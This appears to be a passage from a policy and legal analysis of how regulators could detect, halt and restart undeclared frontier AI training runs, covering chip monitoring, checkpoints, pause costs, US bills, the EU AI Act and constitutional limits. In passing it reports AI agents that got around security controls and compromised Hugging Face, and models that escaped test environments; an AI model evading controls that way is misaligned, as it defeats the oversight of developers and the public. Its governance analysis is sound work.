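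Measuring individual chips gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current while the chip idled and while it ran a language model, and used software to flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would have to sample chips or respond only when many probes raised alarms together.

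The method also depends on a reference recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of data used to set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the regulator would have had no warning that the recording was compromised. An inspector therefore needs to control what the chip runs during the recording.

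Today's chips don't keep trustworthy records. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that the H100 has no sealed log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. They propose sending chips challenges at random times. The regulator stores a large block of random data in a chip's memory and later asks for a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, the answer comes back late. This could expose a chip that its owner had falsely reported as idle, but it reveals little about one the owner admits is busy. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof.

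*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a more thorough system for future chips. At random moments, each chip would save the part of the model in its memory and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that explained every fingerprint.

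The sample can be small. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip saves its memory every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding a fingerprint from the past month. One random inspection then has a 3.8 per cent chance (0.04 × 0.95) of finding the run, and 60 inspections over the year have a 90 per cent chance:

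1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90.

This calculation is for catching a run within a month of its end, which is too late to halt it. To catch a run earlier, Shavit suggests sampling continuously and setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal threshold.

Until such chips exist, inspectors can count hardware, read job records and question staff. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though some of the 28 are not ready for use. These methods are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a run.

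Suspicion of an undeclared run may well come from an employee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The EU's AI Act applies existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. An employee can also tell investigators things that no instrument can measure, such as the planned size of the run and whether managers deliberately withheld the notice.

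For now, a regulator would do best to combine ownership records, cloud records, inspections and whistleblower reports, and to treat power readings as a reason to investigate. It also has to act quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 chips completes about a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run in a week.

### What happens when a run stops

Stopping a training run doesn't destroy it, because training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies from which training can resume. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that training took place as claimed, uses checkpoints that include the weights, the state of the optimiser (which decides how to adjust the weights), and the state of the process that varies the training data. The developer also needs a record of which data the model has already seen.

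An abrupt stop therefore loses only the work done since the last save. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model with 35 billion weights in steps of about an hour, with a save every five steps, so cutting the power would have erased at most about five hours of work. A developer with a few minutes' warning can save first and lose almost nothing.

Checkpoints also make a model harder to contain. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the training of a small Tamil-language model in which software copied checkpoints from the rented machine to other machines, where the developers tested them while training continued. Shutting down the rented machine would have stopped the training but left working copies elsewhere. For most of the run, the logs existed only on the rented machine, so an abrupt shutdown could also have destroyed evidence. A halting order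 should require the developer and compute provider to preserve both logs and checkpoints.

"Halting a run" can therefore mean several different things:

| Measure | What it does | What remains possible | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops training but keeps the latest checkpoint | Resuming later; using the partly trained model | Developer, compute provider, power supplier or a lock in the chip |
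| End the run | Rules out further training of the model | Using existing checkpoints | Developer; the provider can refuse further work |
| Seal the weights | Puts every known copy out of reach | Restoring the model; using hidden copies | Developer, and the provider for copies it stores |
| Forbid internal use | Stops the developer from running the model | Keeping the weights | Developer; the provider can check its own chips |
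| Delete the weights | Destroys every known copy | Training the model again; using hidden copies | Developer, and the provider for copies it stores |

Pausing a run does not stop the developer from using the partly trained model. A model that has completed most of its training may already be very capable, and the developer could use it to write software or to generate training data for a smaller model that needs no notice. A provisional order should therefore pause the run, seal the checkpoints and forbid internal use, except in tests the regulator has agreed to. All three measures are reversible. Permanently ending the run and deleting the weights should wait for a full finding.

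The developer could seal the weights by encrypting every copy and splitting the key with the regulator, so that neither could open the model alone. The regulator would keep a hash of each checkpoint so that it could later confirm that nobody had altered the sealed copy. It would not need a copy of the weights, which matters because a government store of several companies' best models would be an attractive target for thieves.

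### Who can stop it

The developer can stop a run most cleanly, because its engineers can save the model, preserve the logs and shut down the chips in order. If the developer refuses, a compute provider can suspend the job or cut off the customer's access. The building's operator can switch off all the chips from a single point, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a last resort. An electricity company could disconnect the site, but this would affect every other customer in the building, and backup generators might keep the chips running. Cutting the power would also leave copies of the model stored elsewhere intact.

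*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses which of these tools are ready. It considers a coordinated international halt, which would be far broader than an order against one company but would need many of the same tools. The paper rates a measure "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype or if important aspects remain undefined.

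| Readiness | Measures relevant to an undeclared run |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres; controls at the data centre, including switches to turn off chips; outside tests of models; whistleblowers |
| Medium | Moving chips into declared data centres; deciding which data centres to monitor; securing weights; placing auditors inside developers |
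| Low | Chips that report their own location; chips that monitor or restrict their own use; monitoring or restricting use through software |

On these ratings, a government can already stop a run in a known data centre if somebody on site cooperates or if officials can enter the building. It needs new hardware to stop a run remotely without help from anyone on site. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips with a built-in limit on computation and chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. They acknowledge that these hardware changes are not ready to deploy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars,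 while the most pessimistic thought it could never work.

Barnett and colleagues call their ratings preliminary, and one of the high ratings seems generous because it groups switches that turn off chips, which is simple to do, with methods for identifying training from outside measurements, which is still a research problem. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade monitoring by chips and external sensors until there is substantial further research. The power studies of 2026 contribute to that research, but nobody has yet reported a test on a real frontier cluster.

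Putting a lock in every chip would also be risky, because a hacker or hostile official who gained control of the locks could shut down a country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification system for enforcement. The operator of a known data centre can switch off its chips by hand, so locks would mainly be useful for chips that have gone abroad or disappeared.

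In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues write that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres, but may be infeasible once it has spread to personal computers. A frontier model in training is usually still in data centres.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each. If they sit idle, a pause costs

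100,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $6 million a day,

or $42 million a week. The price is an assumption. The list price in *Agaram 2.5B* was $31.92 an hour for a machine with eight H100s in October 2026, or about $4 per chip, which would bring the daily cost to $9.6 million. Companies that rent chips by the tens of thousands normally pay less than the list price. At $2.50, the chips for a whole 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost $174 million, so a month's pause would roughly double the bill.

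Repeating lost work adds little to the cost of idle chips. If the run saved its progress every five hours, an abrupt stop would waste at most $1.25 million of computing. The commercial delay may cost far more than the idle chips, but it's much harder to estimate.

Pausing the run costs less if the chips can do other work. A developer that is usually short of computing power could use them to serve customers or run small experiments. If that work were worth 70 per cent of the chips' price, the pause would cost $1.8 million a day instead of $6 million. The regulator would then need to know that the undeclared run hadn't resumed. Kimpson's method suits this task because the permitted work is known in advance. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into small groups and limiting the connections between them. This would hinder training, which requires chips to exchange large amounts of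 data constantly, but a small group could still answer users' queries mostly on its own.

These figures suggest that a pause of a day or two is proportionate even for an honest mistake, since it costs a few per cent of the price of the run. A pause of several weeks needs a stronger reason than a failure to give notice. The regulator can limit the cost by letting the developer use the chips for other work from the first day and by having staff ready to examine the model without delay.

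### A run that finished before anyone found it

The regulator may learn of a run only after it has ended, when it is too late to halt it. The evidence may come from a whistleblower, old billing records or the model itself. Erben and colleagues point out that a model's performance on standard tests roughly indicates how much compute went into it, so an unexpectedly strong model from a company that has declared nothing is a reason to investigate. By then the weights may be in several places, because they are easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

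Sealing the weights and forbidding their use are still worthwhile, since they give the regulator time to test the model. Deletion is more drastic, but it has a precedent in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built with customers' images.

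These cases show that a regulator can require a company to give up a trained model. They give weaker support for deleting a model because its developer failed to file a notice. In each case the company had allegedly misused data or collected it improperly, so keeping the model would have let it keep the benefit. A developer that failed to file a notice may have trained only on lawful data. The better justification for deletion would be that the model is too dangerous to keep, or that the developer has shown it can't be trusted to keep the model sealed.

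Proving that a company has deleted every copy is also very difficult. The Everalbum order relied on a sworn statement from the company. That may be enough when the main concern is commercial benefit, since a company can't easily sell a product built on a model it claims to have destroyed. It is less reassuring for a dangerous model because people can copy finished weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware, as Shavit notes. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of what the developer made. A regulator should therefore test the sealed model first, keep the logs and hashes, and order deletion only if no safeguard would make the model acceptable.

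### Restarting the run

Before a paused run restarts, the regulator needs to verify that:

- the notice now matches the run. The regulator can compare the declared compute with chip records, the size of the model and its training data, and electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If the meter shows 24,000 megawatt-hours, a developer that admits to five days of training has some explaining to do.
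- the developer has listed every checkpoint, including copies on other machines, and nobody used or trained the model during the pause;
- tests of the latest checkpoint and the developer's risk assessment show that further training is acceptably safe;
- the weights are secure enough for the model's expected capabilities;
- monitoring is in place, and a named person can stop the run at any hour.

If a developer crossed the threshold by accident with a model much like others already on the market, a corrected notice and a short test might be enough. If the developer hid the run, the regulator should trust its records less and rely more on the compute provider's records and independent measurements.

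When training resumes, the regulator first checks that the starting checkpoint has the same hash as the sealed one. It can then verify samples of the training with the method in *SciCheck*. The developer divides the run into short segments and commits to a hash of the checkpoints before it knows which segments the regulator will choose. The regulator then picks segments at random and repeats them. Rounding causes small differences even in honest segments, but altered data or invented results cause larger ones. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, checking 45 random segments would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. The regulator would need access to a trusted computing cluster, and the method has yet to be shown to work on frontier runs, where even a short segment may require thousands of chips.

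The regulator also has to watch the total compute, since a developer that has exceeded one limit may exceed the next. It can set a ceiling in the restart order and require a new notice before the run passes it. Erben and colleagues also mention asking developers to predict, before training a model, how it will perform on tests. For a restarted run, the regulator would compare these predictions with the results at each agreed milestone. If the model were much more capable than predicted, the regulator would have reason to pause the run again and review the risk assessment.

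## When the law should allow a halt

A regulator that finds an undeclared run still needs a legal ground to halt it, even with someone on site who can switch it off. The broadest ground would be the missing notice itself. Belfield seems to favour this, since the statement that non-compliant runs "should be halted" does not require evidence that the model is dangerous. In their 2026 bills, American legislators have mostly made emergency powers depend on danger instead.

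### The case for halting on breach alone

The argument has five premises:

1. Notice lets the state assess a run before there is a finished model.
2. A developer that gives no notice takes that chance away.
3. A model can do harm before its release, through theft or internal use.
4. A later fine can't undo that harm.
5. A pause is cheap and reversible.

If all of this is true, the regulator should stop the run first and find out what it is afterwards.

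Notice is only useful if somebody reads it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem about a proposed gate for new models, which would be only as binding as the capacity of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, allows. If officials would have filed the notice unread, the public lost nothing by its absence, and a halt would protect nobody. A government should therefore acquire the power to halt runs only once it has the staff to review the ones that companies do declare. This also suggests that a pause should last about as long as the review of a timely notice would have taken.

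Most failures to notify will probably be harmless. For example, a developer with 20,000 chips might extend a promising run and file late. The regulator could simply ask for the details while training continued. But on the first day it can't tell this developer from one that is hiding something, and a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, every three days.

At the $6 million a day estimated earlier for idle chips, a two-day pause costs roughly $12 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, treats property damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. A pause that was certain to prevent $1 billion in damage would be worth its cost if the chance of the damage was above 1.2 per cent. If the pause worked only one time in ten, that chance would have to be above 12 per cent, which seems higher than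 the risk in a typical case of late notice. Letting the developer use the chips for other work would cut the cost to $3.6 million and the 12 per cent threshold to 3.6 per cent. A 45-day halt with idle chips costs $270 million, so the chance of damage would have to be above 27 per cent even if the halt was certain to work.

These figures leave out the developer's commercial losses, which would make a halt harder to justify, and any deaths, which would make it easier. Still, they suggest that a missing notice can justify a halt of a few days, particularly if the chips stay in use, and that a halt of several weeks requires evidence about the particular run.

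There is now good evidence that models can do harm before release. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes hundreds of AI agents that worked together, got around security controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI is one of the most closely watched developers, and it isn't clear that a notice of training would have prevented any of this. Thieves can also steal the weights of a model whose training was declared.

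The danger also depends on how far the run has progressed. A model two days into training is hardly worth stealing, while a nearly finished one may already be useful to its developer or a thief. Early in a run, a halt mostly allows time for a review. Later, sealing the checkpoints and banning internal use matter more than pausing the training.

Fines come too late to undo harm, but they can prevent it by making companies careful, which is how most regulation works. They deter less when a company doesn't expect to be caught, when the possible damage exceeds what it could pay, or when the breach is an honest mistake. Fines come too late to undo the harm from a dangerous run whether or not the developer declared it on time. This is a reason to have some power to stop dangerous runs, but it doesn't show that a missing notice should trigger that power.

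A paused run can resume from its existing weights, but the developer cannot recover the lost time, and in a race between companies a few weeks may decide who releases first. This objection to halts has less force than usual here because a developer can avoid the delay by filing a notice. It matters more for long halts and for companies that miscounted their compute in good faith.

Officials can also make mistakes, or use a halt against a company they dislike. A rule that allows a halt for failing to give required notice is harder to abuse than one that requires a finding of danger. Whether a notice was due and whether it arrived are mostly matters of record, while a finding of danger involves a great deal of judgement. Officials could still enforce the notice rule selectively, overlooking a friendly company's late notice and stopping a rival's run for the same fault. Publishing each decision,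 including decisions not to halt, would make this easier to spot.

### Four possible rules

A legislature could respond to an undeclared run in at least four ways.

| Rule | What the regulator must show | What the developer must show to continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | A notice was due and didn't arrive | That it has now filed a proper notice | Stops many harmless runs |
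| Halt unless the developer shows safety | A notice was due and didn't arrive | That further training is acceptably safe | Nobody can yet prove this for a frontier model |
| Halt only on a finding of danger | The run is dangerous | Nothing, until the regulator makes its case | The regulator lacks the information that the notice would have given it |
| Fines only | A notice was due and didn't arrive | Nothing | The run finishes |

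An automatic halt is predictable and gives companies a strong reason to file, but it would also stop the 20,000-chip developer over a notice that was two days late. The closest American bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the act would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers that did not comply could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and no official would have to find the model dangerous first. The ban covers only deployment, so a company could break the programme's rules and keep training.

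Shifting the burden to the developer makes sense because the developer has the evidence. The EU already does something like this when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced. But if the law demanded proof of safety, every pause could become a ban. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports mandatory verification but concedes that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". It would be fairer to ask for what a developer can demonstrate, such as the compute used so far, the security of the weights, and test results that compare the latest checkpoint with models already on the market.

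A rule that requires a finding of danger before a halt protects companies best from mistaken halts, but it also helps developers who hide undeclared runs. The less they reveal, the less evidence the regulator has and the longer the run continues. A company that hid a run of 10^27 FLOP well enough could finish it before anyone could make the finding. If the law allowed only fines, the company could finish even if the regulator found the run on the first day.

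None of the four works well alone, but the law could use them in sequence. The regulator could have the power, though not the duty, to pause a run for up to three days because a notice was missing. It could extend the pause to two weeks if the developer still had not supplied the missing information or could not show the things listed above. A longer pause would require a finding of danger. If the chips sat idle, a three-day pause would cost at most $18 million and a two-week pause at most $84 million, compared with $174 million for the computing in a whole run of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would need more evidence for a more expensive halt, and it would have had time to collect it.

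### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that they had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, seven weeks earlier. According to the Washington Examiner, the draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block deployment of a model that a licensed verifier found too dangerous to release. Section 8 of the July bill goes much further, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model without going to court first.

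The Secretary may do this only if the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

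The first of two stages is a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, but the Secretary can skip these by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent for them. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days after receiving it to request an expedited hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

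A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

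To make an order harder to evade, the bill also applies it to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. The order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer defy it.

The periods are long for a power that is meant to be temporary. A provisional order could last 50% longer than the 29-day training run in the earlier example. That may be acceptable if the Secretary has evidence of an impending disaster, but it would be a disproportionate response to a missing notice.

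#### Would a missing notice be enough?

It would not, in part because the bill doesn't require notice of training. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists registration of large developers, published safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports, and a transparency report before or at deployment. A developer could meet all these duties and start a 10^27 FLOP run without telling anyone in government.

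Even if Congress added a duty to notify, a missing notice wouldn't in itself be a risk of killing 50 people. It might count as supporting evidence if the Secretary also knew, for instance, that the developer's previous model had helped testers design a pathogen and that its security was poor. But an order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk, which is hard when the Secretary knows little about the run beyond its electricity use.

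The bill's definitions could also prevent an early halt. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading a halt would be unlawful until the run passes that figure. A frontier model must also be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as a model that someone makes available or uses in commerce, and a half-trained model may not meet that definition. However, the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and Section 8 expressly covers development. A court would probably read the definitions in a way that gave the power over development some effect, but it would be safer to add the words "or is being trained, or that the developer intends to train".

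Section 8 would leave Congress limited room to create a separate power to halt undeclared runs. The section is the exclusive means by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A three-day pause for a missing notice would have a different basis. But if officials justified the pause "in substantial part" by the danger of an imminent catastrophe, the developer could ask a court to declare it unenforceable. The law creating the new power would have to refer expressly to Section 8 or avoid relying on that danger.

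A statute that creates one power can remove others if it includes an exclusivity clause. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, October 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The other American bills

As of December 2026, several other proposals would let officials stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, and California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act,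 would give one to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Proposal | What triggers a halt | Does it reach training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, through the word "development" | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Reported as a power to block models | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
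| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | Yes, through limits on growth in capabilities and on inputs to development | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No approval for release, or a dangerous model | The approval requirement covers release | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that could cause catastrophic harm | Reported as a power to shut down or slow models | Bipartisan House bill, July 2026 |
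| California AB 1 | An emergency, such as a critical safety incident | Yes, according to press reports | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

None of these proposals is law. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training runs themselves. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the act's emergency power to stop dangerous models as "targeted". But Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is one such input, so a run that used more than its allowance would break a rule about training, and the regulator could show this without predicting a catastrophe. CAISI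 could hardly enforce such limits without knowing which runs were under way, so some form of notice would probably follow.

Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a training run but would have few new ways to learn that one existed.

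The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A company that trained in secret would therefore have to reveal the model before selling it. The requirement would not apply to a company that kept the model for its own use.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Politico reported that companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. That requirement may be more useful than the power to order emergency action, because a developer with a working switch can obey any halting order within minutes. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce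 Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin noted in October in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Members of Congress are generally responding to models that got out of their test environments, and have paid much less attention to undeclared training.

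#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in September 2026 and ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. AB 1 followed on the first day of the new legislative session. Under the bill, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one, according to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that state officials could stop model training in an emergency.

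Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *RTFB* that AB 1 would amend SB 53, lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. It would therefore cover many more runs than the FRONTIER Act. But an undeclared run is not in itself a safety incident, so the state would still need some sign that something had gone wrong. Such signs often come from the companies. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. AB 1 would widen the definition of an incident, shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. An on-site evaluator would probably notice an undeclared run, but only companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would have one.

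A companion bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute companies can devote to AI research and development, and could restrict how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Under either SB 27 or SB 11, a run could be illegal even if the developer had announced it in advance, and notice would become a way to check compliance with a stricter rule.

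Federal law might override a state law that allows a halt. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. But the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

A trigger that depends on danger has to be precise enough to use in a hurry. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the proposals for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who would have the authority to order it, and whether anyone had rehearsed it. The evidence is much easier to specify for a halt based on a breach of the notice requirement, but rehearsal matters just as much.

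### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act requires notice but contains no clear power to halt training. The Commission's main powers over general-purpose models are in Articles 91 to 93.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider, which is the obvious first step when it suspects an undeclared run. Providers risk a fine for incorrect or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It may do this to judge compliance when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

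Article 93 is the closest the Act comes to a halting order. It lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. If an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores any of these requests.

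The duty to notify is in Article 52, which the first of these categories doesn't cover. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify, but it can't base a compliance measure under Article 93 on the missing notice alone. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has little effect if the model isn't on the market yet.

That leaves measures to reduce risk, which in principle include a pause in training. The Commission can argue that it has authority over training because its guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life. The provider has a good counterargument in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the provider was training a new version of a model it already sold in the EU. For a wholly new model, a court could easily side with the provider.

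The procedure is also too slow. Before asking for a pause, the Commission would normally have to request information, find it insufficient or identify a systemic risk, consult the Board, evaluate the model and reach a substantiated concern. A month-long run would be over by then. In practice, the EU can do little more than fine a provider for undeclared training, though it has considerable power over the model once the provider tries to sell it. To stop such runs, the EU would have to amend Article 93 to cover the duties in Article 52, allow interim measures, and make clear that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt training that the Act requires a provider to notify.

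### Constitutional limits in the United States

A developer that received a halting order in the United States would probably challenge it on several constitutional grounds, of which due process looks the most promising.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. This usually means that the government must hold a hearing before it acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out what courts should weigh when deciding how much procedure is necessary: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest.

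The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize and destroy spoiled poultry because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), a closer parallel to halting a training run, the Court upheld a law that let federal officials order a mine to stop work immediately if it threatened public safety or serious environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days.

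Those cases involved danger, so they support Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act better than they support a halt for a missing notice. *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) helps support such a halt. Officials had seized shipments of a food supplement because they thought its labelling misled buyers, although nobody claimed it was harmful. The Court held that the company had no right to a hearing before the seizures, since a court would hear the case afterwards.

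Under the *Mathews* test, a halt based on breach carries a low risk of a mistake, because the regulator can usually prove from documents that a notice was missing. That risk rises if the parties dispute how to count compute, which is another reason to publish the counting rule in advance. Urgency is harder to show. If the regulator has no evidence of danger, a court may well ask why it couldn't give the developer a day to respond. A statute should therefore require a short warning, perhaps 24 hours, unless there are signs that the developer hid the run or might move the weights.

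How soon the hearing comes afterwards also matters. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a harness-racing trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Court accepted a suspension without a prior hearing, but held that the state had to provide a prompt one afterwards. New York's law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, by which time the suspension would have been over. But in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

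The 30 days in the FRONTIER Act fall between these cases. An order under Section 8 can outlast the hearing, which helps the government. But the Secretary issues the order and then either decides the hearing or chooses the official who conducts it, and no court may review a provisional order before a final one replaces it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine the evidence. The bill preserves claims that Section 8 itself is unconstitutional, and a developer would very likely bring one. A right to ask a judge for temporary relief within a few days would make the power much easier to defend. That right would come too late to help a developer during a three-day pause, so the short limit is the better protection in that case.

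#### Speech

Developers could also argue that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when it runs. The law on AI is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

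Training a model looks more like operating a machine than publishing a program. Even if some expression is involved, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) allows rules that incidentally limit expression, provided they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and limit expression no more than necessary. A rule covering every run above a compute threshold has a good chance of meeting this test because it doesn't depend on the content of the model's output.

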